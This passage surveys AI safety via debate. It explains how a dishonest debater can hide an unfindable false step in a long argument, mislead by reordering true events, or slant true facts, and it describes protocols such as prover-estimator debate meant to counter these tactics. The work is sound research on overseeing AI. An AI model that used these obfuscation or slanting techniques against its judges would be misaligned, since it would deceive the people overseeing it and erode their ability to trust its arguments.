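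Edgington's answer to the sorites resembles the one for the preface. Each step is very slightly short of being clearly true, and the shortfalls add up. Keefe objects that the sorites doesn't need a long list of steps. In a line of men where the first is seven feet tall and each of the others is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the one before, the 4,000th is under four feet tall. Someone arguing that he is tall needs only the general claim that anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter than a tall man is also tall. People find this claim as convincing as the individual steps, but on Edgington's theory it is clearly false, so near-truth can't explain why they believe it. The preface has no such short version, because "everything in this book is true" isn't a plausible claim.

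Keefe's objection matters for recursive debate because it means a judge could see the whole fallacy in a single sentence and still accept it. The honest debater's best reply is that the first man in the line is tall and the last one isn't, so the general claim must fail somewhere. This reply is short and easy to check, and the debater can give it in response to the question about the overall answer. They would lose under a rule that required them to name the false step.

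The debaters can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing the vague word with a measurement. If "tall" means at least 72 inches, the step from 72 inches to 71.99 is plainly false. But if the main question is itself vague, such as whether a delay is "reasonable", an exact definition may change it.

### True events in a false order

The dishonest debater has so far had to state the false conclusion, but a story can mislead without stating it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who later breaks up with him and goes out with John. If the story puts the outing first, the same events suggest that it provoked the violence.

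Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from stories like this. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, and had a language model split each one into a list of events in chronological order. They then shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story one event at a time, as though each event had happened after the previous one. For n events, they measured the amount of shuffling as

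D = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

In the easiest false stories, 80–90% of event pairs are in the wrong order. In the hardest, only 5–15% are, or three to six of the 45 pairs in a ten-event story. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 200 false stories and found that nearly all kept the original events intact but changed the meaning.

Each checker had to score how well a story matched the original book or script. The results below give the chance, in per cent, that a checker scored a true version above a false one, so 50 is no better than guessing:

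| Checker | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | single facts | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | single sentences | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | the whole story | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | single facts and the order of events | 65.25 |

FactScore's result was almost inevitable, because every fact in a false story also appears in the original. Even a perfect checker of single facts would give the true and false versions the same score, so a stronger language model wouldn't help. GPT-4o-mini's failure is different, because it was given the whole story and the original. It is a small model from 2024, and newer models may do much better.

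DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed, multiplies the share of events that are correct by a score for their order, and then averages this with the share of correct descriptions. Suppose a story has eight events and two descriptions, all true, but 40% of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its score is

0.8 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68,

whereas a checker of single facts would give it 1. DoveScore and FactScore used the same language model, so the improvement of almost 15 points came from a different method, not from a more capable model. But on the hardest stories, DoveScore reached only 57.87, slightly less than the best model that read the whole story.

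A checker can miss causal relationships as well as order. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, point out that claims often fail because they get cause and effect wrong, but automated fact-checkers have had no dedicated way to test this. Their method compares the chain of events in a claim with the one in the evidence.

Language models also fill in missing relationships. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models truthful social media posts about six real news events. The posts were selected and arranged to suggest a rumour that none of them established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. For example, posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed a police officer at the scene early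 on and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. Some of the rumours may have been true, so the test measures how readily models accept unsupported claims, not how often they are wrong.

Hu and colleagues also tried giving the decision to a majority of five readers, or to a judge model that saw the posts and the readers' reports. Both still accepted more than half of the rumours. They got better results from a separate program that checked only whether any single post directly supported the rumour. Telling the models the result made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. This is a local check on the claim that the posts had left unstated. In debate, though, it would probably also flag sound conclusions that follow only from several facts together.

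Models can slant true facts even when nobody tells them to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three facts in favour of a decision and three against it in each of 160 scenarios. The models wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts they included, but favourable facts tended to come earlier and the wording became more positive. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900". An opponent looking for missing facts would usually find nothing to object to. The study did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's decision.

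### What a better judge could fix

A more careful judge would help when the problem is in the step itself. Once the honest debater has explained about the till, a careful judge is less likely to add the porter's £2 to the £27. A judge with better calibrated confidence could also tell a 96% claim from a nearly certain one, but confirming this would take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a judge is wrong less than once in a thousand rulings, a developer would need about 3,000 rulings in a row without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%), all on the kinds of steps that dishonest debaters choose.

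A better judge doesn't help when the verdict on each step is already right. Even a perfect judge would accept that each lottery ticket will probably lose, and that every event in a MontageLie story took place. The judge needs different material, which the debaters can provide by carrying probabilities up the claim tree, or by stating the order of two events as a separate claim and arguing about that. But it is hard to know which relationship to state. A story with twenty events has 190 pairs whose order might matter, not counting causal relationships, so the judge depends on the honest debater to find the pair whose order does matter.

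## What if one step is false and nobody can find it?

Recursive debate relies on the honest debater to lead the judge to the mistake. If the debate ends at a sound step instead, even a judge who never errs will rule for the wrong side. In the OpenAI debates, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that even they couldn't locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say where the argument failed.

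Barnes and Christiano described these obfuscated arguments in December 2020 and had no fix for them. Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, but Barnes and Christiano newly observed that people arguing in ordinary language could often produce such arguments, and that these were hard to tell from honest ones. Cross-examination doesn't help, because a dishonest debater can commit to every detail of an argument without knowing which detail is false.

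### One false leaf in four

Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks another claim, A, which both sides think is as likely to be true as false and which neither can settle. The argument for F is then:

- 1: A
- 2: A ⇒ F

In logic, "P ⇒ Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. The second is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The honest debater knows that one of them is false but has only an even chance of challenging the right one.

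The dishonest debater can defend each claim by splitting it again, using two more even-odds claims, B and C:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair really would establish the claim above it. If B ⇒ A is true, and its truth implies A, then A is true. But one of the four leaves is always false:

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
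| true | either | true | 2.1 |
| true | either | false | 2.2 |
| false | true | either | 1.1 |
| false | false | either | 1.2 |

In the first row, leaves 1.1 and 1.2 both end in A, which is true, so both are true. A ⇒ F is false, so leaf 2.1 leads from a true claim to a false one and is false. Leaf 2.2 starts from that false claim, so it is true. The other rows work the same way. If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼.

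The second split is more complicated so that it doesn't add a mistake to the argument. If the debater had split A into "B" and "B ⇒ A", B might have been false even when A was true. "B ⇒ A" can't be false when A is true. With the second split, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false.

The dishonest debater can therefore keep splitting without adding mistakes. After ten levels there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and one of them is false. An honest debater who has to guess must pick the false half ten times in a row, which happens in about one in a thousand debates. In the rest, the judge correctly rules that the last leaf is true, and the dishonest debater wins.

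### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A quick test shows it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but no known method for ordinary computers can find them in a reasonable time. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the dishonest debater says it has no such factors. The debater splits this into two claims, that there are no prime factors below some number X and that there are none above X, and chooses X so that both sides find the two claims about equally plausible.

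At least one of these claims is false, but that is all the honest debater can say. A debater who could always tell which part of a range contained a factor could find the smaller factor in about 1,024 steps by repeated halving, and nobody can do this. Conditioning doesn't help. In the spare-key example, it made the honest debater's probabilities consistent but didn't show which floor to search.

The honest debater also has an argument to defend, consisting of a test that identifies RSA-2048 as composite, a lemma, and a proof that the test is reliable if the lemma is true. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step must be wrong although nobody can say which. Any step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest argument.

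Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof, while failing to find a factor is hardly any evidence that none exists. A reader also asked why the judge couldn't check the entire honest proof. That would be enough for a short proof, but a problem arises when the honest argument is also long and any mistakes in it would be just as hard to find.

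### The physics arguments

As far as the team could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics puzzle they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

In ordinary language, the subclaims have to sound relevant. The dishonest debater looks for one that is probably true if their answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. They then defend this subclaim in the same way, and so on. They may eventually reach a subclaim that happens to be true and is therefore safe to defend. Otherwise, they accumulate false assumptions from which it is easy to argue for a false answer.

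In the published trees, the early branches didn't show which half contained the mistake, and the team saw no easy way to find it except by examining every claim. A reader noticed that in the probabilities for the ball on a string, the honest debater had spread the doubt evenly over all the parts, as you would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

The honest trees for these puzzles didn't look much better. The two mentioned earlier, where the debaters' largest difference at a leaf was about 100% against 96%, covered less than half of the full argument. Another honest tree had more than 20 claims but had reached a leaf on only one branch. The debater who wrote it expected to lose if the judge ruled on one particular claim, because they hadn't checked which Wikipedia quotations could support it. They would have had to restructure that part of the argument.

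This evidence comes from a few trees that the researchers built themselves. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that the team hadn't tested this systematically, so it is unclear how often a fresh expert would also fail to find them.

### Why a sound leaf proves so little

Suppose a judge thinks that an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be entirely sound or to contain one false leaf in a random place. The judge checks k different leaves, chosen at random, and they are all true. The probability that the argument is sound is now

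1 / (1 + (1 − k/1,024)).

After checking one leaf and finding no error, the judge can be 50.02% confident that the argument is sound. After 512 leaves, that rises to only 67%, and reaching 95% takes about 970, by which point the judge has read nearly everything. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make this many checks doesn't need a complicated debate. Both debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every step.

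Honest arguments can also show the other warning signs a judge might look for. An obfuscated argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but an honest one may not either. For example, a physicist who sees the answer by intuition has to construct a longer argument for a layperson. Like obfuscated arguments, many honest ones are long and depend on every step.

The honest debater could also argue that the opponent would have found a mistake by now if there were one, but this may not be true, or the honest debater may not know whether it is. Even a debater who does know may have learned it through years of practice and be unable to show the judge. A reader suggested debating whether an argument is of the suspicious kind. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected the same difficulty, because an expert's only reason might be that the approach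 feels messy compared with the many physics problems they have worked on.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust debate only with arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many mistakes. They believed that many important decisions are not supported by any such argument. Experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many more answers than they could prove to a layperson one step at a time.

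### Making the prover find the mistake

Under the older rules, the honest debater has to find the flaw in the dishonest argument. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in July 2026, the side that makes the argument has to find a flaw in the other side's probabilities. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
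2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system uses Bob's new probabilities to draw a random set of true-or-false answers to the subclaims, and works out whether the larger claim would be true given those answers. The result is 1 for true and 0 for false.
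5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. Bob receives the opposite amount.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 90% chance, the larger claim has an 81% chance, and Alice gains 0.81 − 0.60 = 0.21 of the stake on average. Bob could avoid this loss by giving each subclaim about 77%, since 0.77² ≈ 0.6. But if the subclaims are true, Alice can take one of them to the judge and argue that 77% is too low, which earns her 0.23. Bob can delay his loss, but the stakes rise each round.

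Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. When Bob's probabilities are honest, this is all an honest Alice can earn.

Now suppose Alice's conclusion is false, and she has hidden the mistake in one of ten subclaims without knowing which. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice takes one to the judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

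0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If Alice splits each of the ten claims into ten smaller ones and hides the mistake among them, Bob gives each smaller claim a 99% probability of being true, so she can gain at most 0.01 from any one of them. In the logic example with ten levels, Bob would give each leaf about 99.9%. Under the older rules, Alice would win the whole debate if the judge ruled that a leaf was true. Here the same ruling earns her almost nothing, because Bob had already said that the leaf was probably true.

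Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always a Bob who can do this without needing much more computation than Alice. Their proof constructs one by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could benefit from an error. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure in practice, and training would still have to find a suitable Bob.

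The limit on Bob's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, q, because it contains the factor 2^(3q). That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still give a wrong answer to some of them without being caught.

### What the argument must be able to withstand

A dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against a correct argument. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and her conclusion needs all of them. Bob claims that exactly one is false but says he doesn't know which, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion 0%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can't point to an error larger than 10 percentage points in any subclaim.

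An honest Bob would give the same probabilities if one subclaim really were false, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that is less sensitive to errors in individual subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion then has at most a probability

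ρ × ε

of being wrong, however the errors are related. When a conclusion needs ten subclaims, ρ is 10. One of them, chosen at random, could be false every time, so each would be wrong only 10% of the time and the conclusion always would be.

Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that it works. Changing the majority would take 17 reversals. If a random 17 of the 66 were wrong each time, each study would be wrong about 26% of the time, so ρ is 66/17, or roughly 4. If only 50 studies found that it works, one reversal would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

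The main theorem in an early preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. That definition used the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the original three authors, found and fixed the error.

Many arguments in empirical science and law should be fairly stable, because they combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. A defendant's alibi might rest on six witnesses, any four of whom would be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of software written by an AI system. Reading code for bugs is hard, but Alice can supply so many overlapping tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each test a little. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, as was the argument about the choir's discount.

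Alice needs to find only one stable argument for her answer, even if most arguments for it are unstable. For mixed cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proving the mathematical subclaims in Lean and debating the rest. They stress that the protocol is less useful without stability, but not less safe. Bob can still defeat false answers, but some true ones will also fail.

A low ρ in each round isn't enough if there are many rounds. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) of the largest stake, where d is the depth of the argument. If every claim splits into two necessary parts, ρ is just 2, but after ten levels her guaranteed reward is 1/2,048 of the largest stake, and getting a useful training signal takes on the order of a thousand debates. The argument has about that many leaves, so the protocol saves almost no work. It helps when ρ is much smaller than the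 number of subclaims, as with the drug studies.

### Picking a subclaim at random

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit, and he wins if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice must defend it. After the last split, the judge rules on one leaf.

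Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, when in fact most don't. She must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she counts as support, his chance of finding a false one is

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, Bob objects and wins. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, not work out which ones are bad.

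With three levels like this, a dishonest Alice is caught in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates on average. After 192 debates, the chance that she has never been caught is at most 5%. A full tree with 99 subclaims at each split would have 970,299 leaves. Honesty is also the best strategy here whatever the other debater does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

The result assumes a judge who never errs, which matters a lot when Alice's lies show up so rarely. If the judge wrongly rejected one true leaf in a hundred, an honest Alice would lose about two of the 192 debates, and a dishonest one might lose only five. Telling them apart reliably would take many more debates.

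The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better with the same claim tree unless it assumes something about how people reach their judgments, rather than using only the answers they give. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, any protocol without such an assumption needs on the order of 64 human judgments.

### What experiments have tried

No published experiment appears to have tested whether either protocol defeats obfuscated arguments in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a fairly simple experiment in which one language model writes an argument, then both it and an opposing model estimate the probability that each step is true. Researchers could compare the two sets of estimates. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current way of arguing before she changes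 it.

Three recent experiments studied other kinds of debate, and none shows what happens when a debater hides a flaw that neither side can find. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters defend opposite statements for three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn, and nobody splits the argument into smaller claims. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives its debaters a fixed plan of evidence and conclusions and varies the style in which they present it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) pairs a prover with a verifier, but it assumes that the prover defends its real best answer and warns that a strategic prover could defeat the method.

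### Debate without a complete claim tree

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tried to do without the factored cognition hypothesis. His argument relies on rebuttals instead of a tree of small, checkable steps. A *defeater* is an explanation of why a proposal or argument is bad. Demski assumes that every bad argument, including every bad defeater, has a defeater that the judge would accept. This assumption extends Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if some state of the world violated your values, someone could explain to you how.

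Demski is mainly concerned with judges who are easy to manipulate. He imagines someone choosing a delivery route who could check its length but instead approves any route the AI system calls "peaceful" or "democratic". A second debater can point this out, and the judge then checks the length. Rebuttals like this correct a judge's errors, but they don't let the judge settle questions whose answers are too complex to check. Demski therefore claims only that his version works for answers a person could check once someone has stated them.

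In his game, one debater makes a proposal and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new contribution defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing will defeat the new one. A debater earns one point for a successful rebuttal, and the other debater loses two. A debater who concedes loses no points.

For example, suppose someone has found $100, and the first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second concedes. Both debaters end up with −1, but would have had 0 if the second had conceded at once.

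Demski chose the penalty of two points to discourage last-minute lies. Let p be the probability that the debate ends right after a dishonest rebuttal, and suppose that an honest opponent defeats the rebuttal if the debate continues. With a penalty of one point, the lie earns

1 − (1 − p) = p

on average, so it always pays to try. With a penalty of two points, it earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is a loss whenever p is below one half.

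In the comments, Rohin Shah pointed out that the penalty can also deter an honest debater from challenging a lie. If the first debater lies, the second gains a point by exposing the lie but loses two points if the first then finds a convincing dishonest reply. When such a reply is more likely than not, the second debater is safer conceding.

Shah also argued that no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy if every argument, good or bad, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge. Nothing in the game would then distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones. Demski agreed, and conceded that his scoring rule helps only under rather strange assumptions. He still hoped that dishonest rebuttals are harder to find during training, but admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this, and that spelling it out had made him less confident in debate.

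Shah and Demski also disagreed about whether Demski had avoided factored cognition. Standard debate needs only a weak form of it, in which a tree of checkable steps exists and the debaters can find it. Shah argued that Demski's assumption implied such a tree. Demski replied by asking what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The true answer might be fish, but no argument could establish it, so a true answer doesn't always have such a tree. Shah eventually agreed that Demski's assumption didn't imply even the weak form.

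Other readers worried about the length of a debate. One imagined a chain of rebuttals that take 10, 20, 40 and then 80 minutes to explain, each convincing until the next is given. At that rate, the tenth would take 85 hours. Another argued that if the judge can't trust claims that nobody has challenged, a question that requires a very large argument would need an exponential number of debates. Demski answered that he had never meant his version for such questions.

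Obfuscated arguments are a problem for this approach too. Demski assumes that a rebuttal exists, and in the logic example one does, since naming the false leaf would be enough. But the debaters also have to be able to find that leaf.

Another reader pointed out that the judge must also see that a rebuttal applies. The treasurer could do this by comparing 9.12 with 9.30. But a judge in the iceberg debate might understand what it means to use "displacement" in two senses and still be unable to tell whether the dishonest debater had done so.

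## How well do people judge single steps?

The theorems about recursive debate assume that the judge rules correctly on the last step. In January 2020, Ought published an experiment that tested this assumption. Participants rated single steps from short arguments about film reviews without seeing the review or the rest of the argument.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought picked reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert at random. For each one, an expert (an Ought employee) read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with a few subclaims and quotations from the review to support each one. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

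Some participants saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people rated each step, and Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step in the tree passed.

This rule is close to how recursive debate would work with a very good opponent. An opponent who always knew which step the judges would find weakest would send them to that step, so they would accept a tree only if they accepted its weakest step.

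Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 2, subclaims supported the main claim and quotations supported the subclaims. At depth 1, quotations supported the main claim directly. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total. Participants gave 2,722 ratings, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

The depth-0 version was a test of whether people could guess the answers. They couldn't, as the median rating was 50% for both true and false claims.

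Ought combined several ratings into one verdict by choosing a percentile and a threshold. If four people rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step passes if that is above the threshold. The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight ratings per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest rating, so one participant's very low rating could make a whole tree fail.

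In this setting, the participants accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims accepted, was 0.42. Accuracy over all 49 trees was 0.69, while rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51.

However, Ought chose the setting after seeing the data, and others did worse:

| Percentile used | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
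|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.55 |

The counts in the last three rows follow from the rates that Ought published. (Ought's own discussion of the 25th-percentile setting lists nine false claims accepted, one more than its rates imply.)

The results were so sensitive because people disagreed widely about the same step and tended to be too trusting. For most steps, the average rating was above 50% even when the claim was false. The average was therefore not very informative, and the most suspicious participant's rating was often more useful. A depth-2 tree had about 32 ratings, usually including at least one from a suspicious participant. A debate in which one judge rates one step lacks this safeguard.

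### Why the judges went wrong

Ought looked for the causes of the errors under the 25th-percentile setting. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was insulting people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college, but nobody could tell that from the quotations.

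For claims like this, Ought wrote S for the claim, q for the quotation and t for the full review, and described the problem as

P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A careful judge who saw only the step would accept the claim, but would reject it after reading the review. The second expert had read the review but had to answer with quotations of up to 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation could contain it. A debater who could write "The reviewer calls them kids as an insult, and one has a degree" would have had a better chance, though the judge would need a way to check it.

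Another false claim didn't follow from its subclaims. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread, not its politics, and no subclaim covered this point. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because a quotation can't show that something is missing.

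Here the step did contain enough information. A careful reader could have noticed that the subclaims didn't establish the claim, so this was a failure of J(s) = J\*(s), whereas the activists were a failure of J\*(s) = J\*(s, C). Ought's tally suggests that careless or overloaded reading was the commoner problem. Of the nine false claims it lists, judges overlooked missing evidence in eight and faced overly complex steps in eight, while ambiguous or figurative quotations played a part in only three. (A tree could have several causes.)

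Context can still matter for the other errors. Someone who had read the review would have known what the reviewer was excited about, and might have rejected the claim without noticing the gap in the argument. Context can make up for careless reading, so removing it hurts careless judges more than careful ones.

The participants also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections, but some true claims were hard to support with any short quotation. For example, one review praises a film about a woman called Ruth by describing what she puts up with, such as getting stuck in traffic behind a truck that belches smoke and having a stranger in a bar give away the plot of the book she is reading. Readers can tell that the reviewer likes the film from the whole paragraph, but not from any single sentence. Ought expected larger trees to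 help with evidence of this kind.

### What the experiment left out

No group of participants rated the same steps while able to see the review or the complete tree, so the experiment can't show how much isolation worsened people's judgments. They might have disagreed just as much, and been just as trusting, if they had seen everything.

Ought's experiment also did not show that splitting an argument further helps. Depth 1 reached an accuracy of 0.65 under its own best setting, only about two trees behind depth 2. Some depth-2 judges also had up to 400 characters of subclaims to read, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of quotations. The experts knew the purpose of the experiment and looked for claims that suited a depth-2 tree, and the claims were never far removed from the text. Some participants rated several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded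 ratings from people who said it had influenced them.

There were also no debaters to answer each other or choose a step. In the reading-comprehension debates mentioned earlier, debaters quote from a text that the judge can't see, but the judge still sees the argument, so those debates test a weaker kind of isolation.

Owain Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, posted on a forum for AI safety research. Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5 and to claims about entire collections of books. A reader, Wei Dai, later asked whether the post was the final update, since he could find nothing more recent and the results didn't seem conclusive, but he appears to have received no answer.

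### How mathematicians check a line

A written proof should be much better suited to local checks than a film review, since each line is meant to follow from earlier ones, whereas film critics hint at things. The people who check proofs also have years of training, while Ought's participants weren't experts in judging arguments.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they checked short arguments about whole numbers. Seven first looked at the argument's structure, mainly its assumptions, and then went through it line by line.

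The error in one argument could be found only by looking at its structure. The argument was supposed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, but it began by setting n equal to 3m, which assumes the conclusion. That line is fine on its own, because a writer may assume anything, and a judge who saw only a later line couldn't know that the argument had assumed its conclusion. In recursive debate, the honest debater could dispute the implication step at the top of the tree, which puts the assumption next to the claim it is supposed to prove.

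The mathematicians made 225 judgments about individual assertions. In 122 they accepted the assertion immediately, in 20 they rejected it, and in six they couldn't decide. The other 77 took some work. In 15 cases they wrote a small proof of their own, in 33 they gave an informal reason, and in 19 they relied on examples. One mathematician accepted a statement about 3ᵃ + 1 for all even a after trying only a = 2. The statement is true, but a false one that held for a = 2 would have passed the same check.

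They disagreed most about a student's five-line proof with this inference in the middle:

n × n = 3x, so 3 divides n.

The step is correct, because 3 is prime and a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the student didn't mention this theorem. All eight mathematicians supplied it themselves, but five called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended. They weren't sure whether the student's class had already proved the theorem. One reasoned that the exercise would have been pointless if it had, and concluded that the student had skipped the main part of the work.

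So even a one-line inference about whole numbers can depend on context. But the debaters could easily add this context by telling the judge what the class had proved, or by making the theorem a subclaim and arguing about that.

Mathematicians' accounts of how they read aren't entirely reliable. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they checked six short proofs. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time. They would have reached it earlier if they had first skimmed the proof for an overview. One mathematician said afterwards that she would normally scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so.

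The mathematicians switched between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next. If so, much of an expert's checking is fairly local. But each proof fit on a screen, so readers could always look back at earlier lines.

All the mathematicians, but only 55% of the students, rejected a proof containing the false claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also does. A reader can see that the claim is false without the rest of the proof, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. Inexperienced judges can therefore misjudge a step even when it contains everything they need to judge it.

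The mathematicians split six to six on another proof, which relied on "the properties of e", the base of natural logarithms. One mathematician said she would bet that it worked but couldn't tell which definitions the writer had started from. Five of the 12 also rejected a proof that other researchers had used as their example of a valid one, in some cases because they disliked how it was written.

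Larger studies have found that mathematicians agree about some proofs but not others. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) reports that 94 mathematicians who judged five arguments largely agreed about the typical proofs, but not about one that relied on a picture or one that relied on a computer. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether the same short calculus proof was valid. Those who accepted it usually kept their verdict even after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians.

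That last result is a concern for debate, which depends on a judge changing their mind when the honest debater points to the flaw. It may be less serious than it looks, because mathematicians who all understand an objection can still disagree about how much a proof may leave out, and in a debate the honest debater could ask for the missing part instead of arguing about standards.

One of the nine prominent mathematicians interviewed for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia, 2011) said that he didn't always check how each step followed, even when refereeing a paper for a journal. He looked for the main idea, and if it worked, he expected the details to work too. He was using the whole argument as evidence about its steps, which is the reverse of recursive debate. This shortcut is reasonable when authors are trying to be right, but a dishonest debater could exploit it by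 offering an attractive main idea and putting the mistake in the details.

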